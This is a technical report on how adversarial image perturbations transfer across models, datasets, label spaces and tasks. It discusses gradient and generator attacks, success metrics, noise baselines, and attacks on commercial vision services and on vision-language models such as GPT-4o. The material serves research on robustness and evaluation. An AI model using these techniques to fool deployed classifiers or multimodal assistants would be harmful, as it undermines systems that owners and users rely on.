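# Cross-domain and cross-task transfer of adversarial image perturbations

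## What does it mean for an adversarial image to cross domains or tasks?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a neural network err. The image looks much the same to a person, but the network gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Such perturbations frequently transfer, meaning that a change computed on one network also misleads another that wasn't used to compute it. Researchers have mostly studied transfer between networks that sort the same kind of photograph into the same classes. This report covers transfer to networks that learned from other kinds of images, give other labels, or perform another task, such as drawing boxes around objects or finding similar pictures.

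### The panda example

The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the altered photograph a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints this result.

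To pick the direction for each pixel they used the gradient, the quantity that normally guides the adjustment of a network's weights during training. Here the weights stay fixed, and the gradient gives the change in the network's error for a small change in each pixel. Moving every pixel in the direction that raises the error yields the perturbation

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the error. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255 the panda needed a budget of about 1. Work on transfer uses larger ones, typically 8 to 16.

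Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small perturbation is enough. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, the perturbation ε · sign(w) shifts the total by εmn. The budget ε doesn't depend on image size, but the shift grows with n, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Random noise within the same budget shifts the total far less, because its effects cancel out on average. Any claim of transfer therefore needs a noise baseline, meaning the damage that random noise of equal budget does to the same network.

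GoogLeNet both supplied the gradient and made the error. A transfer attack involves two networks: the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, then tries the perturbed image on a target model. Access to the target is white-box if the attacker can read its weights and black-box otherwise. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) divide black-box attacks by what the attacker can see of the target's output: confidence scores, only labels, or nothing. Only the last kind relies purely on transfer. An attack can also be untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as success, or targeted, meaning that it must produce one particular wrong answer.

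### Three ways to make a perturbation

For each image, the attacker repeats the gradient step from the panda example in small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the total change to the budget. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the budget. Repetition makes the attack very strong on the surrogate but can fit it too closely to that network. Wang and colleagues ran ten such steps on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16. The resulting images misled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, VGG-16 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a transformer, 7.5% of the time, although all three had learned the same classes. Two common variants aim to make the attack less specific to the surrogate. The first, momentum, carries part of each earlier step into the next one, and in the same test it raised the figure for VGG-16 to 57.9% and for ViT to 14.5%.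 *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image before some of the gradient computations.

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any image. In the original method, the attacker works through a collection of images and adjusts the pattern until it changes the classifier's labels for most of them. Attacking a new image then only requires adding the pattern to it. According to Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, the drawback is that the attack's success depends on how many images were used to make the pattern.

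A **perturbation generator** is a second network that turns any input image into an adversarial one in a single pass. In Naseer and colleagues' procedure, the generator takes a batch of training images and outputs altered versions. A clipping step brings these within the budget, the surrogate classifies them, and the resulting error signal updates the generator while the surrogate stays frozen. This repeats until training converges. Most of the cross-domain literature uses generators. With a generator, the attacker has both a surrogate and a set of training images, and the two can come from different places, a complication that is easier to overlook with the other two methods.

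### Parts of a network, and the datasets

An image network processes its input in layers. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger structures, and the last layer produces the answer. The layers between the input and the last layer are called intermediate layers. The part of the network that extracts features is called the backbone. Engineers often pretrain it on one large dataset, then reuse it with a new final part for each task. A retrieval or face-matching system outputs an embedding, a vector that represents the image, rather than a class. It then compares this embedding with others by distance.

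The large dataset is nearly always ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, and its images are 32 by 32 pixels. CUB has 11,788 bird photographs in 200 categories. COCO and Pascal VOC, the usual benchmarks for object detection and segmentation, contain everyday scenes with the objects marked by boxes and pixel masks.

### What can differ between surrogate and target

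Architecture is the mildest difference, yet the ResNet-to-ViT figures above show that changing it can remove most of an attack's effect. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) reports a more extreme case in networks that compare two overhead images of the same place and mark what has changed. Gradient attacks succeeded 88.11% of the time on the network that supplied the gradient and an average of 4.43% of the time on the others. The highest transfer rate, 26.59%, was between two networks with the same backbone, but attacks in the opposite direction succeeded only 12.76% of the time, so transfer isn't symmetric.

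Training images can differ in their pixel statistics as well as their content. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* that pixel values vary about twice as much in ImageNet as in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. A generator trained only on ImageNet then has to work on SVHN images with different brightness and contrast.

The surrogate and target may also differ in label space, the set of answers a model can give. A mismatch complicates an untargeted attack but doesn't prevent it in principle. It is harder to get around in a targeted attack, because the attacker can't raise the surrogate's score for a class that the surrogate lacks. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) solved this by aiming at a substitute class. They took two non-overlapping sets of 15 ImageNet classes and assigned one to the surrogate and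 the other to the target. They then ran unaltered images from the surrogate's classes through the target and recorded its answers. If the target often labelled ladybirds as spiders, an attacker who wanted the target to answer "spider" could push the surrogate towards "ladybird".

Finally, the surrogate and target may perform different tasks. Cross-task transfer occurs when an attack crafted on a classifier succeeds against a model that outputs boxes, masks or embeddings. This is not necessarily the hardest case, because a detector's backbone may have been pretrained on ImageNet classification, the same task and data used to train the attacker's ImageNet surrogate.

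These differences usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated them by training 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They attacked each detector with perturbations made on every other one, at a budget of 8. With AutoAttack, a shared backbone mattered most and added 22.34 percentage points to the success rate. With an attack whose perturbations also had to keep working under small random rotations and shifts, shared pretraining (21.25 points) and shared training data (19.03 points) mattered most. The ranking of the differences therefore depends on the attack, and a study that changes only the architecture misses a large part of the problem.

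### From mildest to strictest

The table sorts the common settings by what the attacker has. In a strict cross-domain test, neither the surrogate nor the attacker's training images come from the target's domain. The attacked image still does, because it has to be something the target would normally process.

| Setting | What the attacker holds | What differs from the target | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
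| White-box | The target itself | Nothing | The panda of Goodfellow and colleagues |
| Cross-model | A model with the target's training data and labels | Architecture | ResNet-50 to ViT in Wang and colleagues |
| Foreign images only | A model from the target's domain, training images from elsewhere | Architecture, the attacker's images | Paintings with an ImageNet surrogate in Naseer and colleagues |
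| Disjoint labels | A model with other classes, a few queries to the target | Architecture, training images, labels | Split ImageNet in Inkawhich and colleagues |
| Strict cross-domain | A model and images from another domain | Architecture, training images, usually labels | ImageNet to CUB in Zhang and colleagues |
| Strict cross-domain and cross-task | The same | All of these and the kind of output | An X-ray classifier against a street-scene detector |

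The order is approximate because the disjoint-labels attacker has no model of the target's classes but may query the target, which Zhang and colleagues forbid.

### Why "cross-domain" names several different tests

Authors have used the term for at least three rows of this table. Naseer and colleagues define it strictly, as an attack that uses no model, labels or data from the target's domain. But their headline success rate of about 99% comes from generators that were trained on images such as paintings, with ImageNet classifiers as surrogates, and tested on other ImageNet classifiers. The paper separately reports its strict test, which uses a chest X-ray surrogate.

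The confusion went further for targeted attacks. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) point out in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* that several earlier "cross-domain" methods used a surrogate pretrained on the supposedly unknown dataset, which they call data leakage. They removed this leak in their own tests by training every attack on ImageNet alone, then using it to make CUB classifiers predict a chosen species. CGNC, an earlier method, succeeded about 0.5% of the time, which is chance level for 200 species. Their own method succeeded between 6% and 13% of the time, with a perturbation budget of 16. It takes a picture of the chosen species as a second input, so the attacker needs at least one image from the target's domain at attack time, though none in training.

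More recent work mostly follows Zhang and colleagues. *NAT* (2025), for instance, uses "cross-domain" when it trains a set of generators on ImageNet with a VGG-16 surrogate and then attacks classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars. Surveys define the terms differently. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, would call the same experiment cross-dataset, and Wang and colleagues reserve "cross-domain" for cases where both the task and the meaning of the images change.

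Even ImageNet and CUB are not fully independent. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that some CUB images are also in ImageNet. The duplicates hardly matter, since *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB* found 23 identical pairs, compared with 5,794 test images. The subject matter overlaps more, since ImageNet has classes for goldfinches, juncos and indigo buntings, all of which are also in CUB. The most serious link is probably pretraining. People commonly build a CUB classifier by fine-tuning an ImageNet network, and shared pretraining is one of the factors that raised transfer between the deepfake detectors. A test can therefore meet the strict definition even when the surrogate and target models are related.

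The term "strict" needs the same care as "cross-domain". Mamede and colleagues describe a strict attacker who has no surrogate with the target's backbone or its complete set of manipulated training images. This attacker succeeded on 64.48% of images, compared with averages of 7.21% and 19.52% for the two attacks when the surrogate was an arbitrary other detector. The 64.48% figure counts an image as a success if either attack worked on it with *any* permitted surrogate, so it is an upper bound on the success rate of a single attempt. The surrogate and target also did the same task, classifying images as real or manipulated, and could share their pretraining. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) includes a "strictly black-box" attack on detectors of AI-generated images, in which the attacker knows neither the target's method nor the source of its training data. Accuracy dropped to about 50%, the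 level of guessing, but the surrogate and target again had the same two labels.

### Why the question matters

One practical reason is that a company deploying an image classifier has little cause to publish its training data or its list of classes. Probing the system with thousands of queries costs an attacker money and may alert the owner. The attacker is left with a public model, most likely one trained on ImageNet, and has to hope that the private system shares its weaknesses. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that testing transfer only between models from the same benchmark has probably produced estimates of attack success that are too high. If that is right, published success rates overstate the danger to private systems, and only tests further down the table can show by how much.

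The other reason is scientific. If a pattern computed on photographs of dogs and furniture disrupts a network trained only to tell aircraft apart, the two must have something in common, and it can't be the classes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares universal perturbations added to an image's pixels with ones inserted directly into a classifier's internal activations. Both kinds harmed the networks they came from. The pixel perturbations also worked on new networks, with similar or slightly lower success. The internal ones hardly transferred, and did best when inserted at the first layer. Different classifiers seem to react similarly to the same pixel changes even where their internal representations differ.

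## How is success counted when the two models have different labels?

Scoring doesn't use the surrogate's labels. Researchers compare the target model's answers on a set of test images before and after adding the perturbation. If the images come with labels that the target also uses, as bird photographs do for a bird classifier, counting successes is simple, although researchers count in several ways and their percentages aren't interchangeable. If the images don't have such labels, researchers have to decide what would count as a right answer.

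### Counting a classifier's errors

In the formulas below, f(x) is the target model's prediction for a clean image x, f(x′) is its prediction for the perturbed version x′, y is the true label, t is the label the attacker wants in a targeted attack, and N is the number of images. The symbol # means "number of images with".

| Metric | Formula | Value if the attack does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | #{f(x′) ≠ f(x)} / N | 0 |
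| Accuracy under attack | #{f(x′) = y} / N | The clean accuracy |
| Attack success, all images | #{f(x′) ≠ y} / N | The clean error rate |
| Attack success, first-correct images | #{f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y} / #{f(x) = y} | 0 |
| Targeted success | #{f(x′) = t} / N | The share of images the target already labels t |

Wang and colleagues calculate the success rate over all adversarial images, so images the target model would have mislabeled anyway count as successes unless the test set excludes them. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on whole test sets, which gives the same information because accuracy is one minus the error rate. Inkawhich and colleagues start only from images that the target labels correctly. They also show that two metrics can differ widely for the same attack. Perturbations meant to produce the label "large vehicle" by imitating boats caused errors on 59.9% of images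 but produced that label on only 2.1%.

### Boxes, masks and rankings

Scores for detection and segmentation rest on intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. For segmentation, one computes the IoU between predicted and true pixels for each class and averages over classes, which gives mIoU. For detection, a predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a marked object passes a threshold, often 0.5. Ranking the boxes by confidence and averaging precision (the share of boxes that are correct) over all levels of recall gives the average precision for a class. The mean over classes is mAP. The damage is then

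drop in mAP = mAP(clean images) − mAP(perturbed images),

and likewise for mIoU. Results tables often print only the second term, and authors may describe a difference in points or in per cent. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, left detectors with 12.8 mAP on average, against 16.7 for the strongest rival attack. That is 3.9 points lower, or 23%.

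Retrieval is usually scored by recall at k (R@k), the share of queries with a correct match among the first k results. The damage from a perturbation is the drop in recall, R@k(clean) − R@k(perturbed). This measure doesn't need a label space, but it depends on the size of the collection, because a random ranking of M images with one correct match still reaches a recall of k/M on average.

### Mapping one label set onto another

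Detectors trained on COCO recognize 80 kinds of object, and those trained on Pascal VOC recognize 20, all of which have a counterpart in COCO. Lu and colleagues tested models from each dataset on images from the other and scored only the 20 shared classes. This is reasonable, but it leaves out some of the damage. If an attack makes a COCO detector label a bus as a truck, the bus counts as missed and the score falls. But the score doesn't change if the attack makes the detector report a giraffe in an empty street, because VOC has no giraffe class.

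Merging classes is another way to map labels, and it makes success easier. When Inkawhich and colleagues aimed at dogs, they accepted either of the target model's two dog classes. With 15 classes in all, that doubles the probability of success by chance from 1/15 to 2/15.

### Using the target's clean output as the truth

Sometimes no mapping between the labels is available. Lu and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose labels don't match ImageNet's. They treated its output on each clean image as correct and measured how much of that output remained after the perturbation. They did the same for detectors on ImageNet photographs that had no bounding boxes marked.

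When the target's own output on clean images serves as the reference, its clean performance is 100% by construction. For a classifier, "accuracy" on this scale is 100% minus the fooling rate and doesn't measure how accurate the target was before the attack. If a service mislabels a clean photograph but labels the perturbed one correctly, the attack still counts as a success. These scores also can't be compared directly with scores against human annotations. The detectors Lu and colleagues attacked averaged 7.4 mAP relative to their own clean output on ImageNet and 12.8 mAP against human annotations on COCO and VOC, but the two figures come from different images and start from different clean scores.

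The larger problem is harmless changes. A service that answers "dog" for the clean image and "canine" for the perturbed one has changed its label without making a mistake. Fixed label sets have a milder version of this. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, point out that about 12% of ImageNet's classes are dogs, and that the fooling rate treats a swap of two breeds like a swap of a dog for a vehicle. They propose two remedies:

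- **Rank.** A flip counts only if the original label leaves the target's first K answers. This exposed DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary between classes. In tests on 10,000 images it never pushed the original label below third place, and it nearly always just swapped the top two.
- **Meaning.** A flip counts only if the old and new labels are far enough apart in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. The measure, Wu-Palmer similarity, depends on how deep in the hierarchy the two words' nearest common ancestor lies. Mopuri and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.7. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) uses the same kind of threshold.

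Success rates on commercial services can depend a lot on how many of the top answers are counted. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that a momentum attack on three Chinese vision services succeeded 55.4% of the time on the first answer and 26.7% on the first five. The meaning-based remedy is less dependable, since similarity in meaning doesn't always match visual similarity. Brain coral and jackfruit are far apart in WordNet (0.46) but visually similar to GoogLeNet, so the cut-off counts a fairly understandable confusion as severe.

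The similarity between classes affects comparisons across label spaces. A classifier of 200 bird species has many more similar classes than CIFAR-10, whose classes include ships and horses. The same perturbation would probably flip more labels on the bird classifier, even if it did no more damage to the features.

### Two reference points

Random noise also flips labels, so its flip rate should first be subtracted from the attack's. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, a generator trained on chest X-rays with an X-ray surrogate flipped 22.00% of ResNet-50's labels on ImageNet at a budget of 10. Gaussian noise flipped 18.06%, so the attack added about 4 percentage points. A flip also doesn't always lower accuracy. In the same table, noise flipped 23.59% of VGG-19's labels, but accuracy was still 64.65%, compared with about 72% normally on these images. Many of the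 flips must have replaced one wrong answer with another.

The kind of noise used as a baseline also matters. Most attacks change nearly every pixel by about as much as the budget allows. Noise that changes each pixel by exactly plus or minus ε does the same, but clipped Gaussian noise may use less of the budget and so make the attack look stronger than it is.

For targeted attacks, the baseline is chance. Suppose the attacker tries every image K times, once for each of the target model's K classes. If the model's prediction for an image doesn't depend on the requested class, exactly one of the K attempts succeeds, so the average success rate is 1/K. This is true whether the model predicts the same class for every image or its predictions vary from image to image.

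However, the average must include all classes. Mopuri and colleagues report that a universal perturbation confined GoogLeNet's predictions for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images to 17% of the classes. An attacker who requested one of these "sink" classes would appear to be very good at targeting. The result for a single requested class should therefore be compared with a baseline of how often the target model predicts that class under noise or under a perturbation aimed at another class.

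### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a target model labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly. Random noise changes 150 of its labels, and an attack with the same budget changes 320, so the fooling rates are 15% and 32%. These rates don't determine the model's accuracy. If all 320 labels changed by the attack were originally correct, accuracy falls to 58%. If 100 of them were originally wrong and the attack happens to correct them all, accuracy falls only to 78%.

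Suppose the attack flips 280 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and 10 of the wrong ones become right. Suppose noise flips 120 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, and again 10 of the wrong ones become right. Suppose also that 120 of the attack's flips and 90 of the noise's are between near-synonyms.

| Metric | Clean | Noise | Attack | Attack minus noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, all images | 10.0% | 21.0% | 37.0% | 16.0 |
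| Fooling rate | 0% | 15.0% | 32.0% | 17.0 |
| Attack success, first-correct images | 0% | 13.3% | 31.1% | 17.8 |
| Fooling rate without near-synonyms | 0% | 6.0% | 20.0% | 14.0 |
| Accuracy against true labels | 90.0% | 79.0% | 63.0% | −16.0 |
| Accuracy against clean output | 100% | 85.0% | 68.0% | −17.0 |

An author could truthfully report either 37% or 14% in the abstract. Removing the near-synonyms lowers the success rate but makes the attack look more distinct from noise, because it then causes 3.3 times as many flips as noise does, instead of 2.1 times.

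If an attacker requests a class for each of 1,000 images, spreading the requests evenly over all classes, and the target model outputs the requested class 50 times, the success rate is 5%. That is half the chance rate if the model has 10 classes (10%), but ten times the chance rate if it has 200 (0.5%). These counts can't be used to calculate mAP, mIoU or recall, which need boxes, masks or rankings.

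### What a budget means at different image sizes

Zhang and colleagues use a budget of 10 for every target, but their targets take images from 32 by 32 pixels (CIFAR-10, SVHN) to 448 by 448 (birds, cars, aircraft). A colour image has 3,072 values at the smallest size and 602,112 at the largest. The limit on the change to each value is the same at both sizes, so the total change can be greater in the larger image. With budget ε and n values, the largest allowed perturbation has a Euclidean length of ε√n, which is about 554 for the small image and 7,760 for the large one.

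Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument implies that the larger input should give the attacker more influence over the model's output, provided the weights have the same average size. Trained networks may not meet that condition, so the argument suggests which input size favors the attacker but doesn't provide a correction factor. To compare perturbation sizes fairly, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, divide the sum of the absolute changes by the number of pixels, and the Euclidean length by the square root of that number.

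Several other things change with size:

- A stripe 8 pixels wide spans a quarter of a CIFAR image but 1/56 of a bird photograph, so a generator that paints stripes of fixed width is in effect running two different attacks.
- If the target's software shrinks a 448-pixel image to 32 pixels by averaging, each new pixel merges 196 old ones. A fine pattern of pluses and minuses largely cancels out, although it used the full budget.
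- Contrast differs between datasets. On SVHN's flatter images, a change of 10 is about twice as large, relative to what the image contains, as on ImageNet's.

Measuring a noise baseline separately on each target partly controls for resizing, because the noise is resized in the same way. Saving the perturbed images as PNG or JPG files before testing also helps. Wang and colleagues recommend this because a real system would receive images in that form, and they note that several studies test them as floating-point numbers instead.

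### Language models as judges

Vision-language models answer in sentences rather than labels, so most recent work uses a second model to judge whether the attack succeeded. Li and colleagues' method, M-Attack, alters an image so that the target model describes it as if it were a different, chosen picture. The target model captions both the altered image and the chosen picture, a language model rates how similar the captions are, and a score above 0.3 counts as a success. Li and colleagues also labelled each image with several keywords by hand and had GPT-4o check which of them the caption matched.

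Against GPT-4o, with 100 images and a perturbation budget of 16, the attack succeeded 95% of the time by the similarity score. It matched at least one keyword for 82% of images, more than half the keywords for 54%, and all of them for 13%. Li and colleagues usefully report all four figures, though the paper's title mentions only the one above 90%. Their main comparison includes four earlier attacks but not random noise.

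*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) still uses a similarity of 0.3 as the threshold for success. *DarkLLM* (2026) also reports the average similarity, which is more informative. In its results, a version of M-Attack with one surrogate succeeded on 65.0% of images against GPT-4o, with an average similarity of only 0.31.

A lenient judge can make an attack look more or less successful, depending on how success is defined. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore fine-grained details, which makes it easier for a targeted attack to count as a success. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) uses the target model itself to judge whether an adversarial image and text still match, and instructs it to accept small differences. The attack succeeds there if the target reports a mismatch, so leniency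 makes it harder for the attack to count as a success.

A threshold can also produce a high success rate without any attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) scores captions with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in one space. It counts an attack as successful if the similarity between image and caption falls below the mean for unaltered inputs. If that mean is taken over the whole image set, roughly half of the unaltered images would count as successes too. The paper also averages success over cut-offs from 0.20 to 0.40, so that result at least doesn't depend on a single threshold.

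The attack may also fool a judge that looks at the perturbed image. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) concludes that this probably happened to its CLIP-based score, because the CLIP model and the surrogate were both vision transformers. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) avoids the problem by giving the judge only the clean image and the target's answers, and by choosing a judge with a different architecture from the target. Even then, a model that samples its output can describe the same clean image differently on two runs, so the judge should also score a second run on the clean image and a run on the image with noise added.

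## Can a generator trained on paintings or X-rays fool photograph classifiers?

A generator trained on paintings can fool ImageNet classifiers most of the time, provided the surrogate is also an ImageNet classifier. With a chest X-ray model as the surrogate, the fooling rate at a perturbation budget of 10 drops to between 20% and 49%, compared with 17% to 24% for random noise. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports both results, which are easy to confuse because its abstract mentions paintings, cartoons and medical images in one sentence with a single success rate of about 99%.

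### The earlier generator

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, had already trained generators against ImageNet classifiers. Their generator (GAP) outputs a perturbation, which a scaling step shrinks until its largest value fits the budget. Once trained, it took 0.28 milliseconds per image, while some per-image attacks took minutes. At a budget of 10, it changed 80.8% of VGG-16's labels and 98.3% of Inception-v3's when trained against the same network. Transfer to other networks was weaker: universal patterns with a Euclidean length of 2,000 fooled ResNet-152 on 52.2% of images when made on VGG-16, and VGG-16 on 31.9% when made on ResNet-152. The attacker also trained on ImageNet photographs, the same kind of data the target used.

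### The training loop

Naseer and colleagues kept the generator but changed the training images and the loss. The frozen surrogate scores each clean image x and its perturbed version x′, and the loss compares the two sets of scores. The label y can be whichever ImageNet class scores highest on the clean image, even if that image is a painting of a harbour, so the training images don't need labels of their own.

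The clipping step turns the generator's output G(x) into x′ = clip(min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε))). The min and max move each pixel of G(x) to the nearest value within ε of the original pixel in x, and the outer clip keeps it in the valid range.

Each generator trained for ten epochs on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays. If the generator's output G(x) is far from the input image x everywhere, clipping changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, the full budget, whereas scaling can shrink the whole perturbation because of one extreme pixel.

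### The relativistic loss

Let aₖ be the surrogate's raw score (logit) for class k on the clean image, and a′ₖ its score on the perturbed one. The surrogate's probability for class i on the perturbed image is p′ᵢ = exp(a′ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ). Ordinary cross-entropy is

CE = −log p′ᵧ = −a′ᵧ + log Σₖ exp(a′ₖ).

Differentiating with respect to one score gives

∂CE/∂a′ᵢ = p′ᵢ − [i = y],

where the bracket is 1 for the label's class and 0 for all others.

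The relativistic version subtracts the clean scores first:

RCE = −(a′ᵧ − aᵧ) + log Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ).

The clean scores don't depend on the generator, so they count as constants, and the derivative has the same form:

∂RCE/∂a′ᵢ = rᵢ − [i = y], with rᵢ = exp(a′ᵢ − aᵢ) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ).

Suppose training has just begun and the perturbed image still equals the clean one. The surrogate has 1,000 classes and gives the label a probability of 0.99. With the ordinary loss, the gradient on the label's score is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is small because the surrogate is confident. With the relativistic loss, the differences between the two images' scores are all zero, so every rᵢ is 1/1,000 and the gradient is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999, about 100 times as large. This starting gradient is the same however confident the surrogate is.

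The ordering holds throughout training if y is the surrogate's own top class. We can write rᵧ as exp(a′ᵧ) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ + aᵧ − aₖ). Since aᵧ is the highest clean score, aᵧ − aₖ is never negative, so rᵧ can't exceed p′ᵧ.

This argument works only with raw scores, but the paper's first definition of the loss uses differences between probabilities. Treating those differences as scores in the same formula gives a gradient of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 in the worked case, slightly less than with ordinary cross-entropy. The paper's gradient analysis does use raw scores, and Naseer and colleagues presumably used them in their experiments too, since PyTorch's standard ImageNet networks output raw scores.

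It is less clear why a larger gradient would help. Size alone probably isn't the reason, because Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so making every gradient 100 times larger would change almost nothing. But the relativistic loss also changes the balance between images. Under ordinary cross-entropy, an image with a confidence of 0.5 produces a gradient 50 times as large as one with a confidence of 0.99, while the relativistic loss initially gives them equal weight. One version of Poursaeed and colleagues' loss also avoids the problem by taking the logarithm of the cross-entropy. In the worked case, its gradient has a size of 0.01/0.01005, or 0.995.

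NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper and published its reviews. Two of the three reviewers praised the results but wanted a better explanation of why the loss works.

### How much the loss adds

When the generator was trained on paintings with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate from 79.21% to 86.95% on VGG-16 and from 66.45% to 75.21% on DenseNet-121. The rate also rose by 7 percentage points on VGG-19 and 8.5 on SqueezeNet.

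The gain depends on the surrogate. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, re-ran both generators at a perturbation budget of 10 with five ImageNet surrogates. With paintings as training data, Naseer and colleagues' attack beat GAP by an average of 11.8 points when the surrogate was VGG-16 and 9.1 when it was ResNet-152. With the other three surrogates, it did worse than GAP by less than a point. The original test used only ResNet-152, one of the two surrogates with which the attack beat GAP.

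The re-run also casts doubt on a comparison in the original supplement. There, with both attacks trained against VGG-16, GAP fooled that network on 80.8% of images and the new attack on more than 99%. GAP reached 99.9% in Nakka and Salzmann's re-run, so the original difference probably came from some other detail of the set-up, perhaps scaling versus clipping, and not from the loss.

### Paintings with an ImageNet surrogate

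The 99% figure comes from this setting. The table gives fooling rates at a budget of 10 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The last column is for the older universal perturbation, which was made from ImageNet photographs.

| Surrogate → target | Paintings | Comics | ImageNet photographs | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 → itself | 99.58% | 99.83% | 99.75% | 78.30% |
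| VGG-16 → ResNet-152 | 47.90% | 58.18% | 52.64% | 63.40% |
| ResNet-152 → itself | 98.03% | 94.18% | 99.02% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-152 → VGG-16 | 86.95% | 88.94% | 95.40% | 47.00% |

The generator almost always fools the surrogate, VGG-16. The generator trained on paintings also fools VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, 98.97% of the time. But it fools ResNet-152 less than half the time, and the older universal perturbation fools that network more often than any of the three generators.

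Improving the surrogate helps more than improving the training images. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, the generator trained on paintings fooled three other ordinary ImageNet networks on 98.9% to 99.8% of 1,000 images, but it fooled networks hardened by training on adversarial images only 65% to 75% of the time.

In Nakka and Salzmann's results, Naseer and colleagues' attack fools classifiers an average of 76.5% of the time when its generator is trained on ImageNet photographs, 75.8% with comics, 71.3% with paintings and 37.2% with chest X-rays. These averages exclude each surrogate's result on itself. Paintings and comics show people and everyday objects, so they may be close enough to photographs to replace them, but X-rays are not. A generator trained on X-rays against ResNet-152 fooled ResNet-152 itself only 25.3% of the time. The best result with X-rays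 was 85.6%, when VGG-16 was both surrogate and target, so the abstract's 99% shouldn't be read as covering medical images.

One reviewer noticed that the adversarial images pictured in the paper were all labelled "jigsaw puzzle". This resembles the effect of universal perturbations, which push many different images into a few "sink classes", and suggests that the generator had learned to add much the same texture to every photograph.

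### A chest X-ray surrogate

The stricter experiment replaces the surrogate with CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 that Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. One version has a single output, for pneumonia, and another has 14, one per disease. Naseer and colleagues presumably used more than one output, because with a single output both losses are always zero and the generator can't learn. With the 14-output version, each comic panel in training would get a disease as its label.

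The targets are ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Each cell gives the fooling rates for VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, in that order.

| Training images | Budget 10 | Budget 16 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian noise) | 23.6 / 18.1 / 17.1 | 33.8 / 25.8 / 23.3 | 61.1 / 47.2 / 39.9 |
| Paintings | 47.1 / 31.5 / 29.0 | 66.5 / 47.5 / 44.5 | 87.1 / 69.1 / 63.8 |
| Comics | 48.5 / 33.7 / 31.8 | 67.8 / 51.8 / 50.4 | 87.9 / 71.9 / 71.9 |
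| Chest X-rays | 40.8 / 22.0 / 20.5 | 62.1 / 34.5 / 31.8 | 88.1 / 62.2 / 59.5 |

At a budget of 10, a generator trained on comics beats the noise baseline by 15 to 25 points, so the attack has a real effect even though its surrogate learned to recognise diseases. When the generator is trained on X-rays instead, the margin is 17 points on VGG-19 but only 3 to 4 on the other two networks, and noise that used the full budget could shrink those small margins.

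The paper's conclusion gives success rates of about 88% for the X-ray generator and 72% for the comics generator but doesn't include the perturbation budget. The rates match the results for a budget of 32, an eighth of the full pixel range, where noise alone changes 40% to 61% of labels. The 88% is the X-ray generator's result on VGG-19, which is listed in the conclusion as VGG-16. The same generator reached only about 60% on the other two networks. At a budget of 10, the corresponding rates are 41% for X-rays on VGG-19 and 32% to 34% for comics on the other two networks.

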